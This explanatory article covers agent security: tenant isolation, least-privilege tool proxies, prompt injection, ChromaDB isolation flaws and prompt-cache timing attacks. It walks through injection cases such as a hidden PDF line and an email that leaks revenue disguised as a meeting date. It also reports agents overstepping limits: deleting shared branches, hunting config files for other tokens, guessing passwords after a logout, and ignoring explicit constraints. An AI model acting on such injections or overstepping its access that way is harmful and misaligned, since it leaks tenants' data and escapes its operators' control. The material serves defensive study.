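# Tenant isolation, least-privilege tool access, approval gates and secret-safe audit logs for language model agents

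## How agents read data and take actions, and why the model cannot enforce its own limits

A language model agent is a program that lets a language model use other software to carry out a task. The model receives a request in ordinary language, and besides writing an answer, it can ask for a file, query a database, send a message or move money. It then reads the result and chooses the next step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model calling tools in a loop on a person's behalf. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about an event, saved to a text file, and the agent searches the user's email, retrieves the messages and writes the summary to disk.

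Agents act with somebody's authority, often on systems that hold other people's data, and text they read can mislead them. Engineers limit the harm with four controls in the software around the model: tenant isolation, least-privilege tool access, approval gates, and audit logs that leave out passwords and keys. These controls are outside the model because of the way an agent handles a request.

### One request, step by step

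For example, a bookkeeping service might have two client firms, Alder and Birch. Both store their invoices and letters on the service's servers, and staff at both use the same agent. It has four tools: `search_documents` searches stored files, `read_invoice` fetches one invoice, `issue_refund` refunds a customer, and `send_email` sends an email. A clerk at Alder tells the agent that a customer, Holt Joinery, has complained of being billed twice in March, and asks it to sort it out.

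1. The host, meaning the ordinary program that runs the model, builds the model's input. It joins the service's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the four tools and the clerk's message into one stretch of text.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names `search_documents` and some search terms. Nothing has happened yet; the call is only text in an agreed format.
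3. The host runs the search. This is retrieval: software ranks stored passages by how well they match the query and places the best ones in the model's input.
4. The model now asks for two invoices through `read_invoice`. The host fetches them, and they cover the same job at £480 each.
5. The model proposes `issue_refund` for the later invoice. The host runs the call, and £480 leaves Alder's account.
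6. The model proposes `send_email` to tell Holt Joinery, reads the confirmation and writes a short reply to the clerk. A reply with no tool call in it ends the loop.

The model only produces text. The host carries out the actions the model proposes, so the host can also refuse them. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) conclude that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the decision about whether to allow an action, never as the decision itself.

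The input side is harder to defend. Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that the system prompt, stored memories and tool results all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Labels can mark where each part came from, but a document's author can still write a claim of authority into it, and that claim reaches the model as ordinary tokens. Prompt injection exploits this. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a safety and testing report) for its model Claude Opus 5 defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results that an agent processes during a task. Suppose a passage from step 3 comes from a supplier's PDF and includes a line in white type asking for Alder's customer list by email. If the model follows that line as though the clerk had written it, the injection has worked.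 The supplier needs no access to the bookkeeping service, and the same PDF could work on any other agent that reads it.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

To limit an action, software has to know whose action it is. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. The principals in the Holt Joinery refund include the clerk, her employer, the company that configured the agent, and the agent itself. Surapani and colleagues arrange such parties in layers, from the human user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents down to the tools. They hold that every action should trace back to something a human at the top delegated.

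Authentication establishes who is making a request. The clerk's login shows that she is who she claims to be and that she works for Alder. Authorization determines whether she may take a particular action, such as refunding £480 from Alder's account today. A valid login does not by itself authorize the refund. It is even weaker grounds for the refund when an agent is involved, because the clerk only asked for a problem to be fixed, and the model chose the tool, the invoice and the amount. When an outsider's text steers those choices, the agent uses the clerk's authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

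The enforcement point is the place outside the model where software allows or refuses a request. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check of authority there for every access to every object. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses an earlier check's result, since permissions may have changed. The bookkeeping agent therefore needs a check on the search and on each invoice, as well as on the refund.

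The rule is awkward to apply to agents. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that older systems have stable layers, such as the boundary between an app and the operating system, where a rule can refer to something meaningful. An agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes has no such layer, and a rule about mouse clicks protects very little. The rule is easier to apply to four named tools. Even then, `send_email` takes free text, so a check can compare the address with a list but cannot easily tell whether the message body reveals confidential information.

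### Why an agent might do something dangerous

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature of the company's coding agent in which a second model, instead of a person, approves or blocks risky actions. It lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

Overeagerness, the cause Anthropic documents best, is when the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would accept. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), issued a command to delete shared remote branches that matched a pattern. Another hit a login error and began to search configuration files for other access tokens it could use. The second cause is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, such as when it takes a shared resource for a test copy. When a user asked to cancel "my job", one agent picked the job with the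 closest name, possibly a colleague's, and tried to delete it. The third cause is prompt injection, and the last is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice.

These causes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's staff found an early version of Claude Opus 5 guessing passwords after an accidental logout, which looks like overeagerness but would worry a security team whatever the motive. An enforcement point can work without identifying the cause. If Alder's clerks may refund at most £500, software can block a £5,000 refund whether the model misread a decimal point or followed instructions in a hostile PDF. A defence designed only to detect attackers would miss overeagerness and honest mistakes, the two causes for which Anthropic had specific examples from its own testing.

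### The case against relying on instructions

The easiest way to limit an agent is to put an instruction in its system prompt, such as "never refund more than £500" or "never open Birch's files". The argument that such an instruction is not an access control has four premises.

1. An access control refuses every forbidden request, however someone words it.
2. A written instruction works only through the model's response to it, and that response is a matter of probability. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about training: a model trained never to do something will comply with a likelihood that depends on the input and its context.
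3. Other people can write into the same input, and the model has only the text by which to judge their claims. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, state the principle that context can inform a decision without itself granting authority.
4. People can try again. If an instruction fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A rule that holds 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

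It follows that an instruction can make a forbidden action rarer, while the power to refuse it has to sit at an enforcement point.

The premise most open to dispute is that the system must refuse every time. The argument applies where a single failure is expensive or hard to reverse, such as paying out money or showing Birch's accounts to Alder. Elsewhere, a safeguard that works only most of the time can still be useful, as spam filters are, and nobody needs a guarantee against a clumsily worded email.

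### An experiment with forbidden tools

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), posted in May 2026, measured how well a written instruction keeps an agent to its permitted tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents discover and call tools. Uppala assembled 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub and tagged each with a domain, such as payments or analytics. He then wrote 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool lay outside the agent's permitted domain. The tasks were split evenly among four types: requests that named the forbidden operation, requests that only implied it, requests from a user claiming special rank, and requests that led up to it with a harmless first step. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent for an urgent $5,000 refund.

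Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it saw all the tools from both domains and received no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools, but a system prompt listed the permitted ones by name and forbade the rest. In the third, it saw only the permitted tools because a proxy, a program between the agent and the tools, removed the others. The figures are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

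| Model | No guidance | Written list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models in the left-hand column had received no instruction, so they picked the most relevant tool. Uppala's abstract wrongly attributes that column's range to models under explicit instruction. The written list tests whether a model can enforce its own limits, and the same wording produced very different results across models. Llama almost stopped choosing forbidden tools. Qwen hardly changed, and its rate rose from 52% to 58% on tasks that only implied the forbidden action. Claude Haiku still chose forbidden tools in response to 22% of the claims of special rank. Uppala tried only one prompt, so a better one might work better, but an operator could not have guessed the ranking of these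 models without running the test.

The zeros follow from the design, since no model can pick a tool that is missing from its list. The agent presents the proxy with a signed token that contains its role, and a policy file maps each role to permitted domains. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy returns only tools in those domains. The proxy checks again when the agent calls a tool, so a call also fails if the model invented the tool's name or copied it from injected text. The median delay was about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

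The design probably inflates the failure rates because it forced the models to call a tool. Uppala also ran a test in which the models could decline, using 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. Given the written list alone, Claude Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, which suggests that forced calls explain much of its 11.5% failure rate. Qwen made no call in 35% of cases and Llama in 13%.

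Uppala assumes that the token issuer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. The proxy's guarantee also depends on someone tagging the tools correctly and writing the right policy. The design does not cover an agent that hands work to another agent with wider permissions. The proxy also decides by domain, so an agent that may issue refunds can still refund the wrong customer. Leong's experiments with an external check on file deletion show the same limit. Across 1,350 sandbox trials, no file outside the permitted area was deleted, as one would expect of fixed rules. But inside the permitted area, an agent with valid permission made wrongful deletions in 31 of 42 trials.

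Many written rules have no ready-made check to enforce them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that only about 4–16% of the security rules retrieved from them matched a control built into the product, depending on how strictly a match is defined. The built-in controls can block a named command, but they cannot enforce a ban on committing secrets to a repository, because they match commands and file paths and cannot recognise a secret in a file's contents. A developer can add a scanner for that, but the two bans look alike in writing, and the developer has no indication of which one the software will enforce.

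### Whether better models would change the conclusion

Uppala's three models are small, and much stronger ones are now in use. On a benchmark of 1,130 prompt injection attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts had a 5.5% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.8 and a 2.0% chance against Opus 5. For other companies' models, the chance ranged from 16.5% to 43.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. The trade article *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* emphasizes another Opus 5 result, zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and contrasts it with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never go away entirely.

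That zero, however, was measured with auto mode on, which adds checks outside the agent's own model. Without those checks, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios with extended thinking and in 15 without it. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In its coding tests, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each scenario. Only 0.56% of attempts worked against Opus 5 with extended thinking, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, about a third. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 27, so failures cluster in particular weak spots and the formula for repeated attempts overstates the danger. *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4, but it is a security vendor's own benchmark, so its results deserve some caution.

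Resisting attackers also differs from obeying limits. Anthropic found much less reckless behaviour in Opus 5 than in earlier models, but Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did. A single failure rate can also mislead. In Leong's 14,294 trials, in which planted text urged agents to delete files, the average failure rate was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which deletions counted as failures. Failures largely disappeared when the system prompt prohibited deletion, so clear instructions are well worth writing.

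Better models therefore fail less often, and they may matter most for wrongful actions that an agent's permissions allow, where outside checks are weakest. But they cannot supply missing facts. No model, however capable, can tell from a message alone whether its sender is really the chief financial officer, but the host can look up the account that sent it. In the bookkeeping service, tenant isolation determines whether Birch's records can reach the model while it works for Alder. Least privilege limits which tools the model may use and what it may use them on. Approval gates determine which permitted actions wait for a decision, and audit logs keep a record of what happened without storing passwords or keys.

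## Tenant isolation in document retrieval

The bookkeeping agent's first tool call is a search, which is the first point where Birch's records could reach someone at Alder. Alder and Birch are tenants, customers who share a system but whose data must stay separate. The clerk is a user within one of them. Tenant isolation means that nothing belonging to one tenant can reach another through the shared system.

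Permissions within a tenant follow different rules. Alder can hide its payroll file from the clerk, open it to her for a week while a colleague is away, and then close it again. The documents are Alder's own, and Alder bears the consequences of a mistake. Nobody at Alder can grant access to Birch's documents, so the tenant boundary is a simpler rule with far fewer exceptions, and software can check it first. The service still needs both checks, because tenant isolation alone would leave the payroll file open to every clerk at Alder.

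### Separate databases, namespaces and shared indexes

The bookkeeping service could give each firm its own database, so that a search for Alder runs on a database with none of Birch's documents in it. It could instead run one database with a namespace for each firm, which is a named partition that each search has to specify. Or it could put every firm's documents in a single index, label each passage with its owner, and restrict every search to one owner's passages.

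In a shared index, either the application or the database can add that condition. The database does so through row-level security. An administrator attaches the rule to a table once, and the database applies it to every query from an ordinary account, even if the query's author forgot to filter by tenant.

| Arrangement | Strength | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Strongest: a faulty query has no other tenant's data to return | Highest: each new tenant needs its own database, however little it uses it | The host connects to the wrong database, or one password opens them all |
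| Separate namespaces | Middling: each search covers one partition, but the server can reach all of them | Moderate | A request names another tenant's partition and nothing checks who owns it |
| Shared index, row-level security | Middling: the database adds the condition to every query | Low, plus the upkeep of the rules | The application connects through an account exempt from the rule, or sets the wrong tenant |
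| Shared index, filter added by the application | Weakest: every query has to include the filter | Lowest | One query lacks the filter, or a user's input changes it |

With two client firms, the bookkeeping service can afford separate databases and has little reason to choose anything else. Cost matters more with thousands of small tenants. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that running a full copy of the system for each tenant makes costs grow with the number of tenants instead of with use. Their design shares the language model, which is the most expensive part. A model that receives only Alder's text while it works for Alder can serve Birch next, if nothing remains in caches or agent memory.

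### Relevance and permission

Retrieval software usually cuts documents into chunks of a few hundred words and converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software converts the query in the same way and returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Keyword search instead scores chunks by matching words, and many systems combine the two methods.

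Ownership plays no part in any of these scores. If the clerk searches for "customer billed twice in March", a letter in Birch's files about the same sort of mistake may rank above everything Alder has. Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, call this the relevance-authorization gap. They state the condition for secure retrieval as a rule with two parts:

**return *d* only if relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit**

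Here *q* is the query, *d* a document, *u* the user and θ the lowest relevance score worth returning. *P* is the access policy, which gives either "permit" or "deny" for each pair of user and document. Both conditions must hold, so a document that the policy denies is never returned, however relevant it is. *P* can cover both kinds of permission described at the start of this section by requiring first that *d* belongs to the user's tenant and then that the user may read it. Most systems return a fixed number of best matches instead of everything above a threshold, but the policy check applies in the same way.

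### Where the tenant's identity comes from

The condition protects Birch only if *u* is correct. In the bookkeeping service, the identity should travel like this:

1. The clerk signs in, and the login service issues a signed token that names her and her employer.
2. The host verifies the signature on each request and reads the tenant, Alder, from the token.
3. The model proposes `search_documents` with search terms and nothing else.
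4. The host adds the condition "tenant is Alder" and runs the search.

The tool has no argument for the tenant, so the model cannot supply one. If it had, the hidden line in the supplier's PDF could ask the model to search with the tenant set to Birch, and the filter would then faithfully return Birch's files. (Whose authority the agent should present to other services is a question for least privilege.)

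A filter can fail even when the tenant comes from the login. Spring AI, a Java library for building language model applications, translates filters such as "tenant is Alder and department is sales" into the database's query language. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), an advisory from March, reports that the library inserted users' values into the query without escaping them, that is, without marking quotation marks and operators as ordinary text. If the clerk's screen had a box for the department, someone could type a closing quotation mark, the operator for "or" and a second condition, and the database would return documents that met either condition. In April, Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) reported a similar flaw that affected field names as well as values. Spring fixed the first flaw in versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 and the second in 1.0.6 and 1.1.5. Any value the model writes into a filter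 also needs escaping, since a hostile document may have influenced it.

### Filtering during the search and after it

Software can apply the permission condition during the search or after it. If it filters during the search, which database engineers call predicate pushdown, the database ranks only Alder's chunks. If it filters afterwards, the database ranks every tenant's chunks and returns the best matches, and the host discards those that belong to other tenants. Both methods keep Birch's text away from the model, but filtering afterwards can leave fewer of Alder's chunks because other tenants' chunks take up places in the results.

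Suppose the agent needs five chunks, and the host fetches 25 to allow for losses. Forty firms of equal size use the index, so Alder owns one fortieth of it, and their documents are similar enough that ownership has no bearing on rank. The average number of Alder's chunks among the 25 is

25 × 1/40 = 0.625

or about 0.6. The chance that none of the 25 is Alder's is (39/40)²⁵, which is about 53%, so more than half of all searches would come back empty. The host would have to fetch 200 chunks to average five. Real collections are rarely so evenly mixed, and a search for "Holt Joinery" should favour the firm that has Holt Joinery as a customer. The arithmetic is closest to the truth for generic queries, such as one about late payment terms.

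Arceo and Narsing measured the loss with sqlite-vec, a small database extension that could not filter during the search. They also fetched 25 chunks to fill five places in the results. Recall, the share of the right chunks that the search returned, fell as the collection grew.

| Chunks in the index | Recall | Time per search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 3.8 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 3.9 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 5.2 ms |
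| 50,000 | 0.002 | 11.4 ms |

Nothing leaked at any size, and the searches stayed fast, so an operator who watched only for leaks and delays would notice no problem. But the agent might tell the clerk that Alder has no second invoice for Holt Joinery. An unusually short result also hints that other tenants hold a lot on the same subject. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee does not cover indirect clues of this kind.

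Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search. They state that these keep recall at 1.000 at every size, but they measured only filtering after the search. The recommendation is sound, but an engineer should test the particular product, because some fast indexes find near matches first and filter them afterwards, which again leaves too few results. Arceo and Narsing's open-source framework, OGX, checks the results again after every search, whichever database it uses. This adds little overhead and catches cases where the database ignores its filter.

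### An experiment with three tenants

*Securing the Agent*, which Arceo and Narsing presented in May 2026, also tested how often a search without a permission check leaks. They invented three tenants, a finance, an engineering and a legal department, and gave each 100 documents of about 512 tokens on partly overlapping topics. They varied whether the search applied the permission check and whether the agent's loop ran on the client, meaning the user's side, or on the server that holds the documents.

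The tests ran 300 legitimate queries, 300 cross-tenant probes (such as a finance user's query for engineering documents) and 90 prompt injection probes on each of the four combinations. The injection probes were of four types: orders to ignore earlier instructions, claims to be someone else, requests for a debugging mode, and attempts to manipulate the context. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one chunk the user had no right to see.

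| Where the loop ran | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 80.0% | 3.6 s |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0% | 3.4 s |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 62.2% | 7.5 s |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0% | 6.4 s |

Without the check, plain questions leaked forbidden chunks more often than injection attacks did. Relevance ranking returned the chunks without any trickery, and the extra wording of an injection probably made the query a worse match. With the check, the wording made no difference because the forbidden chunks never reached the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 studies of systems that feed retrieved text to a model. It likewise concludes that neither injection detection nor a better-behaved model prevents the extraction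 of private documents by itself.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The round trip to the login server took about 14 milliseconds, looking up the tenant's store took 5, and the policy decision took less than one. The outside model's response time varied by much more than this, which is why the checked versions in the table look faster. Arceo and Narsing also report that the check did not reduce throughput, but their figures are mixed. At 25 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 5.4 to 4.2 queries per second on the client and rose from 2.2 to 2.6 on the server. Noise may account for both changes.

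In a separate test with artificial embeddings, built so that different tenants' documents were nearly identical, 52% of queries run without the check leaked another tenant's text. The check also raised the share of relevant chunks among the top five from 0.200 to 0.433, because it removed other tenants' irrelevant text from the results.

The zeros depend on four assumptions, which Arceo and Narsing state openly:

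- **A1:** the login system assigns each token to the correct tenant.
- **A2:** the system labels each document with its owner when it arrives, and nobody can change the label afterwards.
- **A3:** the model may reveal anything it receives, so isolation has to happen before the software assembles the model's input.
- **A4:** the database applies the filters it receives.

A3 is a cautious assumption and does no harm if it is wrong, but the other three have to be true. The experiment did not seriously test A1, because it used a mock login that matched tokens to tenants. The flaws in Spring AI show how A4 can fail in software that people use. The 0% result is good evidence that the design works when its parts work, but much weaker evidence of how often those parts fail.

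The client-side version with the check also had a leak rate of 0%, but it protects Birch less because a program on the user's side decides whether to call the checked search. Arceo and Narsing's test client always called it, but somebody at Alder who controlled the program could make it call an unchecked search instead, and the leak rate would return to the value in the first row of the table. When the loop runs on the server, users choose what to ask but can't control how the search runs. Running the loop there added about three seconds per answer in this test, and Arceo and Narsing accept client-side loops where all the tenants trust one another.

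### One unchecked path in ChromaDB

Moving the check to the server helps only if every route through the server includes it. In June 2026 the AI security firm HiddenLayer published four advisories about ChromaDB, an open-source database for embeddings. Each ChromaDB tenant contains databases, and each database contains collections of documents. Every collection has a name and a long unique identifier.

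Suppose each bookkeeping client had its own tenant in ChromaDB and connected to it directly. A person with a valid Birch login, who has come across the identifier of an Alder collection, could read it as follows:

1. They send a read request to V1, an older set of web addresses that the server still supports. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) reports that V1 passes an empty value for the tenant to the authorization check on every request of this kind.
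2. The built-in check looks up whether this user may read. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) found that it compares the action with the user's role and ignores which tenant, database or collection the request concerns. The Birch user may read, so the check passes.
3. The server looks up the collection. According to HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026), the lookup includes a tenant condition when a request gives a name but omits it when the request gives an identifier. Alder's documents come back.

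The same route allows writing and deletion if the user's role permits them. According to a comment in the code, step 3 omits the filter because an identifier picks out exactly one collection. It does, but that doesn't establish that the caller is allowed to read the collection. "IDOR" in the advisory's title stands for insecure direct object reference, the standard name for this mistake.

Fixing one step would not have been enough. An operator could replace the built-in check with one that examines tenants, but requests through V1 would not include a tenant to examine, and operators cannot switch V1 off. On the newer addresses, a Birch user could truthfully name Birch as the tenant and still give Alder's identifier. A check on the tenant's name would pass, and the lookup would ignore the tenant. HiddenLayer found the same omission in ChromaDB's newer Rust code, including the version that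 HiddenLayer says runs the company's cloud service.

HiddenLayer rated each flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2026-8828 Detail*, the US government's record of the Rust flaw, shows no rating from the national standards institute. An attacker needs a login and an identifier. Red Hat notes that the V1 flaw does not let anyone run code on the server. HiddenLayer says it first contacted ChromaDB's developers in February 2026 and had received no response when it began publishing in May. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), a public vulnerability record last changed on 28 October, still lists the Python lookup flaw as affecting version 0.4.17 "or later".

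The danger is smaller where tenants never connect to the database themselves. If only the host can reach ChromaDB, and it works out the collection from the clerk's login, a Birch user can't submit Alder's identifier. The danger returns if `search_documents` accepts a collection identifier as an argument, because the model then supplies it. Developers can fix this directly by making the lookup require both the identifier and the tenant. They can catch later omissions with a test that logs in as Birch and tries Alder's identifiers at every address the server offers, including old ones.

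### A graph search that crosses the boundary later

Some systems add a second stage after the search. They keep a graph that links each chunk to the people, companies and products it mentions, and use it to find related documents that the search missed. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, showed that the combined system can be insecure even when the search stage is secure.

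Suppose Alder and Birch both buy hosting from CloudCorp. The clerk's search returns an Alder invoice that mentions CloudCorp, and the permission check rightly allows it. The software then follows a link from the invoice to CloudCorp's entry in the graph. That entry belongs to no tenant, because several tenants' documents mention the company. A second link leads from CloudCorp to a confidential Birch contract, and the software adds the contract to the model's input. Every leak Thornton recorded happened on this second step.

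He measured the effect on three collections. Each percentage is the share of queries that brought at least one unauthorized item into the model's input.

| Collection | Groups treated as tenants | First search only | With graph search | With a check on every item reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented business documents | Four organisations | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron | Five departments | 0% | 69.5% | 0% |
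| 887 sections of company annual reports | Four industries | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

The first row comes from 350 ordinary questions, asked without an attacker. On average, a question brought in 16 unauthorized items out of about 110. Planted documents raised the leak rate only from 95% to 100% in Thornton's attack tests. Removing well-known shared names from the graph would not stop the leaks. When Thornton generated the invented documents without deliberate overlap between organisations, 93% of the attack queries tested still leaked, because the software also linked documents through dates, sums of money and generic terms.

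In these figures, Thornton counts an item as unauthorized if it belongs to another tenant or if it is too sensitive for the user, so some of the leaks may have stayed within one tenant. The Enron "tenants" are departments of a single company. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the percentages do not measure only leaks between customers.

Thornton measured the 0% in the first-search column on ChromaDB, which by HiddenLayer's account had the flaws described above. His queries all went through a working tenant filter, so the result is no evidence about other access paths.

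Thornton's repair applies the permission condition to everything the graph search reaches, which added less than a millisecond. It also removed every shared entry, such as CloudCorp, because shared entries have no owner and so fail the condition. The model's input shrank from about 110 items to 56. Thornton concedes that this is close to switching off the links through shared entries. His version discarded items only after the search had finished, so Alder's other documents about CloudCorp stayed in the results. Stopping the search at each ownerless entry would have lost most of them.

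He suggests a finer rule, which he has not tested. It would label CloudCorp with every tenant that mentions it, let a search pass through if the user's tenant is on the list, and check ownership when the search reaches a document. This rule would need care over what the entry contains, because in Thornton's system an entry that reaches the model includes its main relationships to other entries, and some of those could come from Birch's documents. His leak counts exclude entries, so they would not detect such a leak.

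### An answer that several people will read

The retrieval condition covers only one user, *u*. Even if every document satisfies it, tenants may not be isolated when somebody else reads the answer. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, Microsoft, September 2025) gives an example with an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. His email contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her files, finds revenue of $7 million, and suggests 7 May. The date looks harmless to Alice, so she sends the reply, and Bob learns the revenue.

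If Alice works at Alder and Bob at Birch, information has crossed the tenant boundary even though the search used Alice's login and returned only documents she may read. A filter on outgoing text would have to recognise a date as a revenue figure. Bhatt and colleagues therefore require permission from everyone involved. With *R* as the set of people who will read the answer, including the user, the condition becomes:

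**return *d* only if relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*r*, *d*) = permit for every *r* in *R***

The readers in *R* include everyone copied in on an email and everyone who can open a shared document that the assistant helps to write. If any reader lacks permission to see a retrieved document, the system must either get the user's explicit consent or leave the document out. An assistant that sends email without review must leave it out. Bhatt and colleagues argue from examples and report no success rates for the attack. They acknowledge that permission lists can be wrong or out of date, and any such errors carry over to the rule's decisions.

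Applied strictly, the rule would stop much ordinary work. The clerk wants to send Holt Joinery an explanation of two invoices, but the agent could retrieve neither invoice because Holt Joinery has no access to Alder's files. Tenant isolation must therefore let a tenant disclose its own documents and forbid only disclosure that the owner has not authorized. Isolation then depends mostly on consent, and the timing of that consent matters. Alice approved only the finished draft, in which the revenue figure looked like a date. It would be more useful to name the document to her before the model reads it and ask whether Bob may know what it contains.

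## Tenant isolation in caches, memory, conversations and trained models

The bookkeeping service could filter every search correctly and still let Birch learn about Alder's business. Once an invoice reaches the model, its text leaves copies and traces in caches that save repeated work, in the agent's notes from earlier conversations, in the connections that carry replies, and sometimes in a model's weights. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and concluded that leaks can start at many points between the stored document and the answer. Where to put a protection depends on where the leak starts.

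### Prompt caches and response times

Before a language model writes its first word, it processes the whole input and computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values (unrelated to encryption keys). A key-value cache stores these numbers. If a later request begins with the same text, the server reuses them and processes only the rest. Each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it, so the requests must match from the first token. Agents benefit a great deal because every request begins with the same system prompt and tool descriptions.

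A shared cache affects how long Birch waits, even though it never returns Alder's text to Birch. A request that matches something in the cache usually gets its first token sooner, so Birch can learn that another user recently sent text with a particular beginning. Researchers have used these timing differences to recover parts of hidden prompts. If each tenant has its own cache, Birch's requests can match only Birch's earlier ones.

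Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 model providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts made of 5,000 random letters, which no one outside the test could have cached by chance. They compared response times for 250 prompts that began with text another user had just sent with those for 250 entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache among all their customers. After hearing of the results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

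Those changes don't protect customers who reach a provider through somebody else's account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many providers under its own credentials. The tests ran in November and December 2025, with one account as the victim and another as the attacker.

| Provider | Separate accounts, no gateway | Gateway's shared credentials | Gateway, each user's own credentials |
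|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing in every response that reported a cached-token count | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing, visible in response times | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Sharing in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

The bookkeeping service probably resembles the gateway. If it uses one provider account for all its clients, the provider cannot tell Alder from Birch. Separate provider accounts would fix this. The host could also put a different identifier at the start of each tenant's input, which should prevent matches wherever the provider requires identical openings. It should also remove the count of cached tokens from replies, since that count revealed the sharing at Groq when response times did not.

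Giving each tenant a separate cache makes answers slower. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published timing attacks against three models on a server with a shared cache. The most successful attack identified a hidden detail 92.4% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 6.2% of the time on one with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process text, so a cache match saves more time and is easier to notice. Separate caches cut every attack's success rate to 1% or less, but raised the median wait for the first token on the larger model by about 45%.

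Yan and Zhang's defence keeps the cache shared. It counts how many different continuations users try after the same sensitive opening, and once the count passes a limit, it delays replies so that matches take as long as misses. The attacks then succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and ordinary public prompts slowed by no more than 1.5%. However, the defence has to recognise which openings are sensitive, and it doesn't delay the first guess. A service that runs its own model can more simply share the cached system prompt, which contains no client's data, and separate everything after it by client.

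### Caches that reuse whole answers

A semantic cache stores finished answers. As *LaCache* (2026) describes it, the server compares each new question with stored ones and, if one is similar enough, returns its answer without running the model.

Suppose a clerk at Alder asks which customers are overdue, and a clerk at Birch asks the same thing a minute later. If the two companies share a cache, Birch gets Alder's list without any attack. The retrieval filter doesn't prevent this because the cached answer is returned without a search. A stricter similarity threshold wouldn't help either, since the two questions may be identical. The host has to keep a separate cache for each tenant and, within Alder, for each group of users with the same permissions.

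Developers can easily miss this step. Microsoft's *llm-semantic-cache-lookup policy*, the documentation for a cache in its Azure cloud service, lists the setting that divides the cache by user or group as optional. It also warns that reused answers may be incorrect, outdated or unsafe.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness to plant answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, crafted questions that the cache confused with a victim's unrelated question, so that the victim received an answer the attacker had influenced. The crafted questions matched 86% of the time in tests of ordinary answers and 90.6% of the time in tests of an agent's tool calls. They argue that the danger comes with the design, because a cache that matches loosely enough to save money will also match some questions it shouldn't. If *h* is the probability that the cache reuses a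 particular answer, and *c* is the probability that this answer is right for the incoming question, then

**share of reuses that are wrong ≥ 1 − *c*/*h***

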